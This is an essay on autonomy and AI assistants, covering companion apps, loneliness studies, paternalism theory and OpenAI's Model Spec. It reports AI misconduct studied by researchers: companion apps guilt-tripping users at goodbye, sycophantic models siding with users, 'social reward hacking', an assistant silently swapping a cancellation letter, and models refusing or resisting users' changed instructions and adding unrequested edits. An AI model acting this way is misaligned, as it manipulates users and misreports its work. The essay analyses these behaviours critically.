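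### What happens at goodbye

Even if Henrik approves of having a companion, he may not approve of everything it does to keep him talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond when users try to leave. They had a language model play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to these goodbyes used an emotional tactic to prolong the conversation. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, and the most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used these tactics, so a company can evidently offer companionship without them.

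To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random and could stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows what they did on average.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
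| "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user hadn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A promise to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Curiosity helped explain why people stayed when the app offered to tell them one more thing, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after each of the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply, and found that three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving and 43% seemed to be answering out of politeness. In a further experiment, the tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

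In these results, the replies closest to "I'll miss you" kept people for less than half a minute longer than a plain goodbye did, whereas Tom stayed for twenty minutes. But the participants had only just met Jessie, and guilt, which had no measurable effect on them, may matter more to someone with a long attachment. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account or leaving it idle. If Henrik keeps up his evenings partly because he thinks the companion would suffer without him, his approval probably rests on a false belief, and even a procedural theorist should be less confident in that approval.

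The experiment also shows why approving of a companion doesn't mean endorsing everything it does. A woman who types twice that she is leaving hasn't endorsed the extra minute she spends in the app, however fond she is of it. A procedural theorist can accept Henrik's reliance and still object to anything that keeps him up after he has said goodnight.

### Loneliness and other people

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. After adjusting for how long people used the chatbot, those who used either voice ended the study slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed.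 People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but they were also less dependent, which is some evidence against the view that confiding in a chatbot makes people dependent on it.

In Fang and colleagues' study, participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, saw other people less and were more dependent on it at the end, even after accounting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot. Average use was only about five minutes a day, and most participants had never used a companion app, so few of them were in a position like Henrik's.

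Users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, are a closer match. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 of them, and surveyed 439 of those again about a year later. Those who had used the app most intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. People who remained heavily engaged had somewhat lower well-being, and spending less time with others in person statistically accounted for most of that link. But Zhang and colleagues measured time with others only in the second survey, along with current use, so they can't rule out that people turned to the app because they were already seeing less of their friends.

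A newer trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to showing cause and effect. It randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and software blocked more than thirty of these assistants. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked an AI. The break had no significant effect on mood or general psychological well-being.

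Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group was still less lonely and also felt more competent and more autonomous, by just under a fifth of a standard deviation each. The differences in competence and autonomy had not been significant when the break ended, and only 442 people answered the follow-up. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, not for comfort. All of them had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, an offer the most dependent users would probably refuse.

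The rise in felt autonomy does not show that autonomy itself rose, because people can feel that they run their own lives when they don't. The Deferential Wife, for example, might score well on such a questionnaire. Loneliness is not a loss of autonomy either, since a lighthouse keeper can be lonely and entirely self-governing. The trials are still relevant to the causal version of the relational account, which holds that other people help keep a person autonomous. They also give Henrik facts he might want before he decides whether he still approves.

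### Comfort that takes the user's side

Much of the comfort people get from an assistant consists of agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

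In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers had set half of the AIs to flatter and half not to. People who talked to a flattering AI rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply.

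Participants nevertheless trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, and that these answers were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or that person's point of view.

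Leila's case, the *one-sided validation*, is therefore realistic. But the experiments all compared flattering replies with unflattering ones, and in the imagined quarrels the unflattering reply told people they were at fault. The experiments don't show what participants would have thought if they had talked to nobody. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions straight afterwards, not whether they later apologised. The "dependence" in the title means trust and willingness to return after one session, which is much less than Henrik's attachment.

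In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, the researchers told some people that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. This made no significant difference to how much the flattery swayed them, so knowing that his companion is an AI may not protect Henrik's judgment. If he complains about his daughter and the companion always agrees, he may become surer that she is unreasonable without noticing why. Christman's test would then apply to that belief, which Henrik never chose, as well as to his choice of companion.

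### Dependence in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. Deferring to someone doesn't count as disempowerment by itself, because adults sometimes choose to hand over authority. By this definition, Henrik's reliance would disempower him only if it distorted his beliefs, values or actions.

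People can seldom tell from a transcript what a user really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, using a language model to rate it. The most common severe type, in which the assistant might badly distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. The rates rose with the user's emotional attachment and reliance.

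Some users relied on the assistant far more than Henrik did. The researchers describe users who asked whether to shower or eat first, and a pattern of people saying they couldn't make a decision without help. About a quarter of the conversations with at least moderate reliance involved people who had no other support or had rejected it. In most of the rest, the assistant filled gaps in the support people had. Since the researchers looked at each conversation separately, they couldn't tell whether the assistant had caused the isolation, or what these people would have done without the assistant.

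They also found a few users who clearly regretted relying on Claude. In about 50 cases, people had sent a partner, relative or former partner a message that Claude had written or coached them to write, and then said things like "it wasn't me". This closely resembles the alienation Christman describes.

Users' high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations came from a separate sample of more than 500,000. Ratings fell below average, however, when users had already acted against their values or judgment, which the researchers often identified from expressions of regret. They stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. People seem to rate an assistant lower once they can see that it has led them astray, so ratings are of little help when users never find out.

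### Relief, make-believe and users' own terms

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews evidence that companions also help people. In one study, talking to a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another, college students who used a wellness companion for six weeks ended with better emotional and general well-being than students without it. But texting a randomly chosen fellow participant every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot every day, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

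Isolated people may benefit most from AI companions and also be at the greatest risk of harm. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises research in which companions helped isolated users feel heard, but heavy and dependent use could displace human contact, particularly for people who had little of it. Without a companion, a widower may spend the evening watching television rather than having dinner with friends. Knox and colleagues suggest comparing a companion both with having none and with having a better-designed one. Henrik could easily be better off with his companion than he would be alone, but worse off than he would be with one that didn't keep him from going to bed.

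Comfort can also support self-government directly. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* found that some people used a chatbot to rehearse difficult conversations, and valued being able to speak without being judged or owing anything in return. If Henrik uses an AI companion to practise telling his daughter that he doesn't want to sell the house, and then tells her, the companion has helped him run his own life.

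Some users set the terms of their relationships with AI companions. In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43 and analysed more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. People wrote instructions for how their companions should behave, and some moved a companion to another company's product to preserve it. Five of the 13 interviewees also had human partners, and four of those partners knew about the AI. These people knew what they wanted and acted on it, though Lee and colleagues recruited mainly from communities of enthusiasts. The users had a good deal of control over their companions, but found that changes by the company, such as new models and safety restrictions, disrupted their relationships more than public opinion or their own social circles did.

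People who choose to depend emotionally on a chatbot are not necessarily deluded. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with characters in fiction. It draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who argued that readers play a game of make-believe, as children do when they pretend a cup is a stethoscope. A reader can weep for a character without thinking that the character exists. A woman who had set up ChatGPT as her boyfriend said she didn't believe he was real, but "the effects that he has on my life are real".

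The comparison with fiction is a better defence of Henrik's grasp of reality than of his companion. Voinea and colleagues point out that fiction can make people less resistant to the views it presents. A chatbot also responds to each user, and its developer can monitor the conversations and change how it behaves, whereas a novelist can't revise a book while someone is reading it. Henrik can ask his companion whether to sell the house, which he can't ask a character in Dostoevsky, and the answer could affect his decision.

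### Preferences formed inside the relationship

Even if Henrik's approval is sincere and well informed, the companion may have partly produced it. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that developers usually try to make an AI do what its users want, and treat those wants as fixed and independent of the AI. In a long relationship, however, the AI influences both what a person wants and how he judges whether he is getting it. His satisfaction can't be the only standard for judging the relationship, because the relationship helped to produce it. Kirk and colleagues use "socioaffective alignment" to mean making an AI serve human goals while accounting for how the person and the AI influence each other.

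The danger they have in mind is "social reward hacking". In AI research, reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. Even if nobody planned it, an AI companion trained for long conversations might similarly learn to make people want long conversations, in ways that harm their well-being.

There is some evidence that AI companions can create demand for themselves. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment that varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users. People who talked to relationship-seeking versions became about 6 percentage points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who talked to relationship-avoiding versions. The effect was greatest when the model sought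 a relationship only moderately. People who felt more distress at being separated from the AI also wanted more companionship from it, although this is only a correlation.

One objection is that human relationships also change the tastes by which people judge them. Henrik's wife changed what he wanted over forty years, and he judged the marriage by tastes he had acquired in it. If that disqualified his approval, hardly anyone's approval of their own marriage would count. But Kirk and colleagues need only the weaker claim that approval from inside a relationship isn't sufficient evidence, and most people accept this about marriage. When a friend says she is happy with a domineering husband, we would like to know whether she still thinks so after a month away from him.

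The further standard is harder to specify. Kirk and colleagues appeal to a psychological theory that everyone needs competence, autonomy and close ties to others. This gives researchers something to measure, but it also assumes a view of the good life that Henrik may not share. If he has never cared much for company, a developer who rated his evenings lower for lacking it would be imposing an ideal on him. Kirk and colleagues also propose helping users notice patterns that they "would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them". This is essentially Christman's test, and it is the better standard for autonomy because it leaves the judgment to Henrik, though the companion can't be his only help in reaching it.

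### Findings that would change each verdict

A procedural theorist should want to know whether people still approve of relying on a companion app after a period away from it. Researchers could adapt the design that Zhao and colleagues used. They would recruit several hundred people who rely on such an app and approve of doing so, then randomly assign half to go without it for a month and half for a single day. At the end, they would tell all participants how the app handles goodbyes and how much time they had been spending with other people, then ask whether they still approved of relying on it.

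The first week of the break is too early to ask Henrik whether he approves of his dependence. Someone who misses a companion badly may say anything to get it back, and distress at separation isn't evidence of lost autonomy, since a loving husband feels it too. His judgment after a month away isn't automatically the true one either, because a month of early nights also influences him. But if he approved before the break and still approves after it, knowing the facts, it would be hard to maintain that the companion was manufacturing his consent. If he came back dismayed at how he had been living, his earlier approval would count for much less.

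A relational theorist would look mainly at what happened to the person's human ties. Suppose Henrik stopped going to his chess club because his AI companion was easier company, and now wishes he hadn't. Relational and procedural theorists could agree that something had gone wrong, the relational theorist because he lost those ties and the procedural theorist because he rejects how he lost them. If he doesn't miss the club, they disagree. A relational theorist may suspect that he stopped wanting the club because he no longer has it, like the fox in Elster's *Sour Grapes*, while a procedural theorist will want some sign that he would reject the change if he understood it.

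Better terms could also reassure the relational theorist. The company would have less power over Henrik if users could take a companion's memory and character to another provider, and actually did so when they disliked an update. If he also kept his friends, the main remaining objection would be that a companion can't give real recognition. That is a reason for him to want other people too, but not to give up the companion.

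To find out whether dependence weakens people's skills, researchers would have to test what they can do without the assistant. They could offer a companion to a random selection of lonely adults and follow them for a year, along with a similar group who weren't offered one. At the start and end, each person would discuss a real disagreement with a friend or relative, and raters who didn't know who had a companion would judge how well they understood the other side. The researchers could also record whether people asked for help when they needed it and kept to their decisions. On the skills view, a clear decline among companion users would be a loss of autonomy even if they were delighted with their companions. If the users did as well as everyone else, the skills view would give no reason to object to how Henrik spends his evenings, even if he never went back to the chess club.

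## Whether an assistant may protect autonomy against a user's wishes

Suppose researchers found that AI companions weaken people's skills, and Henrik heard about it and said he didn't mind. His assistant could still act on the finding to protect his autonomy, though he hasn't asked it to. It could withhold an opinion he asks for, slow him down with questions, or urge him to ring a friend instead.

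Lying to Henrik for his own good would clearly be paternalism, but declining to give an opinion might not interfere with him at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes a father who doubts that his daughter can handle money, so he leaves her share to another child to spend on her behalf. She had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say that he interfered with her liberty. But she could reasonably resent his low opinion of her judgment, and Henrik could resent an assistant's refusal to give an opinion for the same reason.

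### Soft and hard paternalism

In the usual example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and we can't warn him because we don't speak his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, but would let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him even then.

Feinberg defended the soft view in *Harm to Self*. He wrote that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else". He considered a choice less than fully voluntary if someone made it under duress, without knowing an important fact, while too upset to think clearly, or without much care. Few choices are free of all these defects, so he required only that a choice be "voluntary enough". His test is stricter when the harm would be greater or harder to reverse, like the risk-related standard for decision-making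 capacity. An assistant that follows this test may hold Ruth's email until it has told her that the hospital plans to close her ward, but must send it if she still wants the job.

Feinberg's view also rules out an assistant overriding a user's wishes on the grounds that the user will later approve. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, imagines young people who choose to smoke because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. Their future regret doesn't make a ban soft paternalism, because the decision is theirs now.

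Arneson thinks the soft view is unstable. Feinberg compared persons to sovereign states. A state may base its economic policy on delusions without giving its neighbours a right to invade, so the comparison supports leaving people alone even when they act on false beliefs. But if serious harm justifies interference, it is odd that interference becomes wrong as soon as the choice is just voluntary enough. Arneson concludes that no right against paternalism can be absolute, since the interference may be slight and the good at stake enormous. He is probably right, but this matters mostly in emergencies, since little is at stake when an assistant declines to choose someone's supper.

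### Conly's case for coercion

In *Against Autonomy*, Conly defends hard paternalism by law. She would ban cigarettes and make restaurants serve smaller portions. If the man next to you is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink, and doesn't believe your warning, you grab his arm. Conly thinks many ordinary choices are like this. A smoker may know the statistics without grasping what they mean for him, and most smokers wish they had never started. She finds no clear point at which people become informed or their choices become voluntary. She thinks interference is justified whenever it does more good than harm, counting the psychological burden on the people it restricts as a harm.

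She also rejects nudges, which steer people towards a better option without removing the others. She argues that they are manipulative and still let people choose badly.

Conly presents the laws she defends as helping people achieve goals they already have. *Coercive paternalism and back-door perfectionism* (2014) argues that her view tends towards imposing an ideal of living well. The danger is greatest with pleasures that carry some risk. If we treat every choice to pursue them as an error in reasoning, we rule out the possibility that someone weighed the risk and accepted it.

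Her argument gives little support to an overprotective assistant. She wants a democratically elected government, not individuals, to interfere with people's choices, and users didn't elect the company that makes the assistant. She also thinks people value autonomy too highly, so she wouldn't restrict them to preserve it.

Mill's argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery is a closer fit, since it justifies restricting someone's autonomy now to protect more of it later. But someone who relies on an assistant can normally stop, unlike Oshana's voluntary slave, so the argument is strong only where the arrangement is hard to reverse.

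### Whether substantive accounts invite interference

Procedural accounts support only soft paternalism, because a choice that someone endorses in the right way is already their own. The threshold view of capacity gives the same result for anyone above the threshold. The skills view gives an assistant a reason to help people practise deciding, but it does not by itself justify making them practise.

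Substantive accounts seem to allow more interference. Soft paternalism permits interference when a choice isn't really the person's own, and a substantive account implies that some calm, sincere, well-informed choices aren't. Someone who overrules a contentedly submissive wife can then claim to be a soft paternalist. Constitutive relational accounts raise the same worry, and Oshana accepts part of the conclusion. Khader quotes her as writing that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" to preserve a competent person's autonomy.

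Khader adds that these accounts can hide what people lose through interference. Suppose Lydia, the lawyer who straightens her hair for work, has come to enjoy doing it. A ban might eventually give women like her more options, but it would also take away something she cares about. If options are part of autonomy, the ban's defenders can say that she has gained autonomy overall without considering what she has lost.

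Some defenders answer that people's protection from coercion rests on something other than autonomy. Mackenzie appeals to rationality, and Stoljar to harm. Khader finds this ad hoc because objections to coercion usually rest on autonomy.

A better reply is that judging a choice less than autonomous doesn't by itself give anyone the right to overrule it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an adult whose independence is severely limited by outside pressure but who can still reflect and choose. Intervening against her will might be justified in the end, but it shows her less respect than letting her make her own mistakes. Whoever intervenes also needs to show that they have the authority to do so, understand her situation better than she does, and won't make it worse.

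Attempts to protect a user's autonomy against her wishes may well reduce it. Christman (2014) points out that a paternalist's own actions can affect whether the other person is autonomous. One example is a doctor who treated his wife's outbursts as signs of instability. An assistant that kept asking a religious woman whether her beliefs were really hers could have a similar effect.

This reply requires substantive theorists to concede that a basic ability to choose, rather than autonomy in their full sense, protects people from interference. *Autonomy and Settling* goes further and bases the protection on well-being, partly so that it would hold despite general doubts about whether people are autonomous. The concession seems worth making, because a developer can then use a substantive account to decide what help to offer the submissive wife, such as information about earning her own money,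 without using it to refuse what she asks for.

### A woman who delegates her everyday decisions

Petra is 44 and schedules operations at a hospital. By the end of the workday, she is sick of making decisions. She tells her assistant to decide from now on what she eats and wears, when she exercises, which invitations she accepts and what she does on Sundays. She doesn't want a list of options. She is well, knows what she is asking for, and can cancel whenever she likes.

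If the assistant complies with Petra's request, a procedural theorist has no objection, and neither does anyone who asks only whether she is competent. Oshana would object little, because Petra can take the decisions back. Decisions about invitations are more troubling than decisions about suppers. *Who's in Charge?* lists delegating value-laden decisions, including those about relationships, as a warning sign. If the assistant turns down her brother's invitation because she looks tired, it has made a decision about her family. On the skills view, the objection grows stronger as she gets out of practice at making decisions herself.

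The assistant could instead start at once and review the arrangement with her every three months. It would show her what it had decided, point out anything surprising, such as that she hasn't seen her brother since spring, and ask whether she wants any decisions back. This answers most of the relational worry, because people are more likely to take decisions back if they can see what has happened. Each review also gives her a chance to endorse the arrangement again, which matters to the procedural theorist. But approving a list is easier than choosing, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that AI suggestions can influence what people write and think even when they keep final approval. On the skills view, the assistant should therefore offer her a Sunday to plan for herself. She can say no, and if she doesn't want the reviews either, the assistant should stop them.

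The assistant can harmlessly ask her to reflect before it starts if that means asking one useful question, such as whether there are any decisions she would rather keep, which it needs to know anyway. Feinberg's test doesn't support making her wait a week or justify herself, because nothing suggests that her choice isn't voluntary. It would support a delay if she had written at three in the morning, in despair after a break-up.

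Only the skills view and the more demanding relational accounts give any reason to refuse, and neither gives a good one. A refusal wouldn't teach the user to choose, since she could eat the same takeaway every night or use another company's product. It would also imply that a capable adult's reasons don't count.

Doing as Petra asks, but with reviews she can switch off, therefore does best across the accounts. It is also close to what most people seem to want. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Many were happy for AI to do much of a task as long as they kept oversight, approval or the final decision, and those who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted to hand over less. These findings support offering reviews to everyone, but not imposing them on Petra, whose preference is less common.

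After two years she might be unable to order from a menu without asking the assistant. It should tell her what it has noticed, once and plainly. If she doesn't mind, it can carry on. If she is dismayed, she has a new reason to change the arrangement, and the assistant can help her do it.

### Instructions to one's later self

Petra could also decide in advance how much resistance she wants. In June she might tell the assistant to make her plan one Sunday a month, even if she complains then. Some employees similarly commit part of their future pay rises to their pensions before they receive them.

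*When History Overrides Intent* describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn how the program fitted together. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. A procedural theorist can approve of the refusal because the programmer, not the assistant's developer, had authorised it.

Advance instructions are harder to defend when the user isn't pleased to be held to them. Feinberg's theory lets people bind themselves, since a voluntary choice now can limit what they may do later. But Petra is as competent in September as she was in June. If she says that her mother is ill and she can't face planning anything, the June instruction shouldn't take precedence. If she gives no reason, the assistant can't tell whether her resolve has weakened or she has changed her mind, and she may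 not be sure herself.

An earlier instruction has most authority when the later self can't decide at all. In advance care planning, for example, people record their wishes about treatment in case they become too ill to express them. Even a clear instruction rarely covers everything that happens later. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explores using an AI agent as a patient's proxy in such planning, and asks whether it should act conservatively, assertively or neutrally.

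When a competent user has given an advance instruction, the assistant should normally respond with a reminder or a delay, not a refusal. It can tell Petra what she said in June and then do as she asks. If she wants a stricter commitment, she can set the terms of release, such as being allowed to cancel only after a night's sleep. The instruction should also expire unless she renews it, and it should carry little weight if the assistant talked her into it.

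### Making people stop and think

Designers have tested ways to make people think before they accept a computer's advice. In the experiment *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to request it. People in these groups were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong than people who simply saw its suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this over-reliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others, so the users who most need such designs may benefit least from them.

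A developer that relied on ratings would remove the friction that worked. It still has reason to consider the ratings, since people may dislike a delay because it wastes their time. Some answers in the meal experiment were wrong, but nobody can score Petra's choice of how to spend a Sunday that way.

Wei Yang's experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* is closer to her case because it concerned people who had changed their minds. In an invented scenario, 360 US adults managed a $10,000 investment in a start-up and worked with an assistant on a letter to persuade others to invest. After the main investor withdrew money, all the participants chose to pull out and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were scripted, and the script varied at random.

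When the assistant just wrote the letter, 88% of people sent it. When it first questioned the decision or openly resisted, between 47% and 60% did. Even when it merely asked whether they would like to hear its view, only 61% sent the letter. Mentioning the reasons people had given earlier made no detectable difference compared with questioning the decision in general terms.

In another version, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, and didn't point out the change. Three quarters of people sent that letter, and only 12% sent a cancellation. People in this version rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than the one that had followed instructions. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 11 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel.

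Switching the letter is wrong on every account. The friction is harder to judge, because the experiment doesn't show whether people who stopped had changed their minds about cancelling or had just been put off. Even among the 60 people whose assistant obeyed at once, 26 said at the end that they would rather suspend than cancel, and at least 19 of those had already sent the cancellation. A pause might have helped them. But the money was imaginary, and participants couldn't edit the letter themselves.

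Yang also tested whether real models resist in this way. A simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing the removal of an employee, then asked for a message that went against the earlier conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Without the earlier conversation, all five models tested wrote such messages every time. When models did write the message, 36% of the time they made changes the executive hadn't requested, such as adding apologies. Newer models may behave differently, but the comparison suggests that a long conversation can make an assistant less willing to let someone change direction.

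Yang recommends that the assistant follow the current instruction, disclose any important departure from it outside the document, and pause to ask only when the stakes justify the interruption. Cancelling an investment may be important enough to justify asking, but changing Petra's supper isn't.

### One default for millions

A friend who thinks Petra has become too dependent on her assistant can say so. The friend knows her, has to live with her reaction, and is one of several people she might listen to. A developer that builds the same remark into its assistant says it to every user, including people for whom it is false or insulting.

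The developer can't avoid the problem by doing nothing. Defenders of nudges argue that any way of presenting options makes people more likely to choose some of them. For example, more people save when employers enrol staff in a pension automatically and let them leave easily. An assistant that never offers to hand decisions back also has a default, which favours continued reliance.

Suppose ten million people make Petra's request, and reviews lead one in fifty to reclaim a decision they are glad to have back. The reviews help 200,000 people and mildly annoy some of the other 9.8 million. Conly would weigh the benefit against the annoyance. Feinberg could also accept the reviews, because a question that people can skip hardly interferes with them. He couldn't accept refusing all ten million requests in order to help the same 200,000, even if the benefits outweighed the harms. *Relational conceptions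 of paternalism* makes a related point about public health, that people who complain about the "nanny state" often fail to distinguish trivial freedoms from important ones.

Average results also may not show who benefits. Arneson argues that an absolute right against paternalism seems too plausible when we forget that some people, through no fault of their own, are much worse at choosing than others. That is a fair reason to design defaults for people who choose badly. But reviews won't serve that purpose if they mostly help users who already like to reflect, as the designs in the meal experiment did.

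A developer's mistaken idea of independence can push millions of people in the same direction, whereas a friend's affects only a few. In some families, adults consult their parents about most large decisions, and an assistant that urged them to think for themselves would be promoting one culture's ideal. Users should therefore be able to see that a review is a default, learn why it is there and turn it off permanently. The developer could test the reviews by giving them to a random half of the people who delegate their decisions. After six months, the developer could ask both halves which decisions they would like to make themselves and whether they are making them. If the reviews made no difference, the developer would have little reason to keep interrupting Petra.

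## Which account of autonomy published specifications assume

Developers write the rules that determine whether Petra gets her reviews and whether she can switch them off. They publish many of their rules in alignment specifications, which often mention autonomy or agency. Those words alone don't show which account of autonomy a document assumes, because every account uses them.

The rules themselves are better evidence. Here, a document assumes an account if its rules lead to the same verdict as that account in cases where the accounts disagree. Marta's case is of little use because what the assistant did to her was wrong on nearly every account. The accounts disagree more about other cases. Ruth tells her assistant to accept a job that it predicts she will regret. Petra hands over her everyday decisions, Henrik has chosen to depend on a companion, and a wife asks whether she should leave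 her husband. Under procedural accounts, the assistant should mostly do as these people ask once they know the relevant facts. Relational accounts and the skills view give it reasons to hold back.

It also matters who can switch a rule off. If Petra can cancel her reviews, she gets the arrangement she chose, as a procedural theorist would want, even if the developer added the reviews to protect her skills. If she can't cancel them, the developer has put her skills ahead of her choice. A rule may match an account of autonomy even though the company wrote it for an unrelated reason, such as fear of lawsuits, so the test shows how an assistant following the document would treat people, not what the company believes about autonomy.

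### The Model Spec of October 2025

In the October 27, 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) described the assistant as a tool for empowering people and aimed to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to customise the tool, as far as was safe and feasible. Autonomy here seems to mean little more than getting the tool to do what one wants.

The rest of the document is more specific. OpenAI gave each rule one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule during a conversation, and only OpenAI can change a system-level one. Developers who build products on the model can change developer-level rules. Users can cancel a user-level rule by saying so, and a guideline stops applying as soon as the context suggests the user wants something else. OpenAI preferred to put as many rules as possible at guideline level, to avoid being paternalistic.

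On most subjects, this edition is content-neutral. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, an assistant that starts by asking her to justify the company ethically breaks the rules. OpenAI told the model to assume, without evidence to the contrary, that people have a weak preference for kindness, truth and the flourishing of humanity. This adds a small substantive element, but a user's instructions override it, so the wife who wants to live in obedience to her husband would still get help planning that life.

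The assistant would also have to respect Ruth's final decision, though it may object, as a conscientious employee would, when a request seems to go against her interests. It must not go beyond the task she gave it, even for her own good. In one of OpenAI's examples, the assistant can advise a user who is having trouble with a peer but must never contact the peer. OpenAI also warned that people who have to confirm every trivial step may get used to confirming everything. A procedural theorist should share that worry, since approval given out of habit is poor evidence of what someone endorses.

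The Spec also forbade the assistant to have an agenda of its own, on the grounds that forming one's own opinions is part of autonomy. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the rule in an earlier edition barred the assistant from steering people by emphasising some viewpoints and leaving out others. That would cover the *selective persuasion* of Marta. Every account except bare endorsement supports such a rule.

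One of OpenAI's root-level rules overrides a user's considered request. A 41-year-old father of two young daughters who is thinking of voting for a certain candidate asks the assistant to change his mind, so that he can test his beliefs. He chose the method and knows its purpose, so a procedural theorist should let the assistant tailor its case to him, just as it may remind the unhappy gambler of his daughter. But OpenAI allowed the assistant to give him only relevant information and general arguments for the other side. The reason is to stop people from getting tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate, not to protect his autonomy.

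The rule on real-world ties is harder to reconcile with a procedural account. It barred the assistant from encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself. OpenAI put it at root level, so Henrik couldn't have waived it, however carefully he had thought about his evenings. This restriction fits a relational account, although concern for his well-being could lead to the same rule.

OpenAI was similarly cautious about break-ups. In August 2025 it announced that if a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT shouldn't give an answer but should ask questions and help her weigh the pros and cons. This rules out the *personal verdict*, which procedural accounts and the threshold view of capacity both allow when a capable adult asks for it. OpenAI's 2025 rules were therefore procedural about business plans but much less so about break-ups. The skills view comes closest to supporting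 its position on break-ups.

### Helping people decide without deciding for them

When OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, it made facilitating human agency one of the five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The Spec's rules mostly let users decide how much strengthening they want, although the value itself sounds like a capacity-based account of autonomy.

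Mowshowitz quotes the OpenAI passage that bears most directly on Ruth. OpenAI warns that a model risks paternalism or worse if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how a user might respond to information she lacks, or to a chance to think again, and it can raise these things with her. For example, someone about to send an angry email might regret it on reflection. But the model must not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

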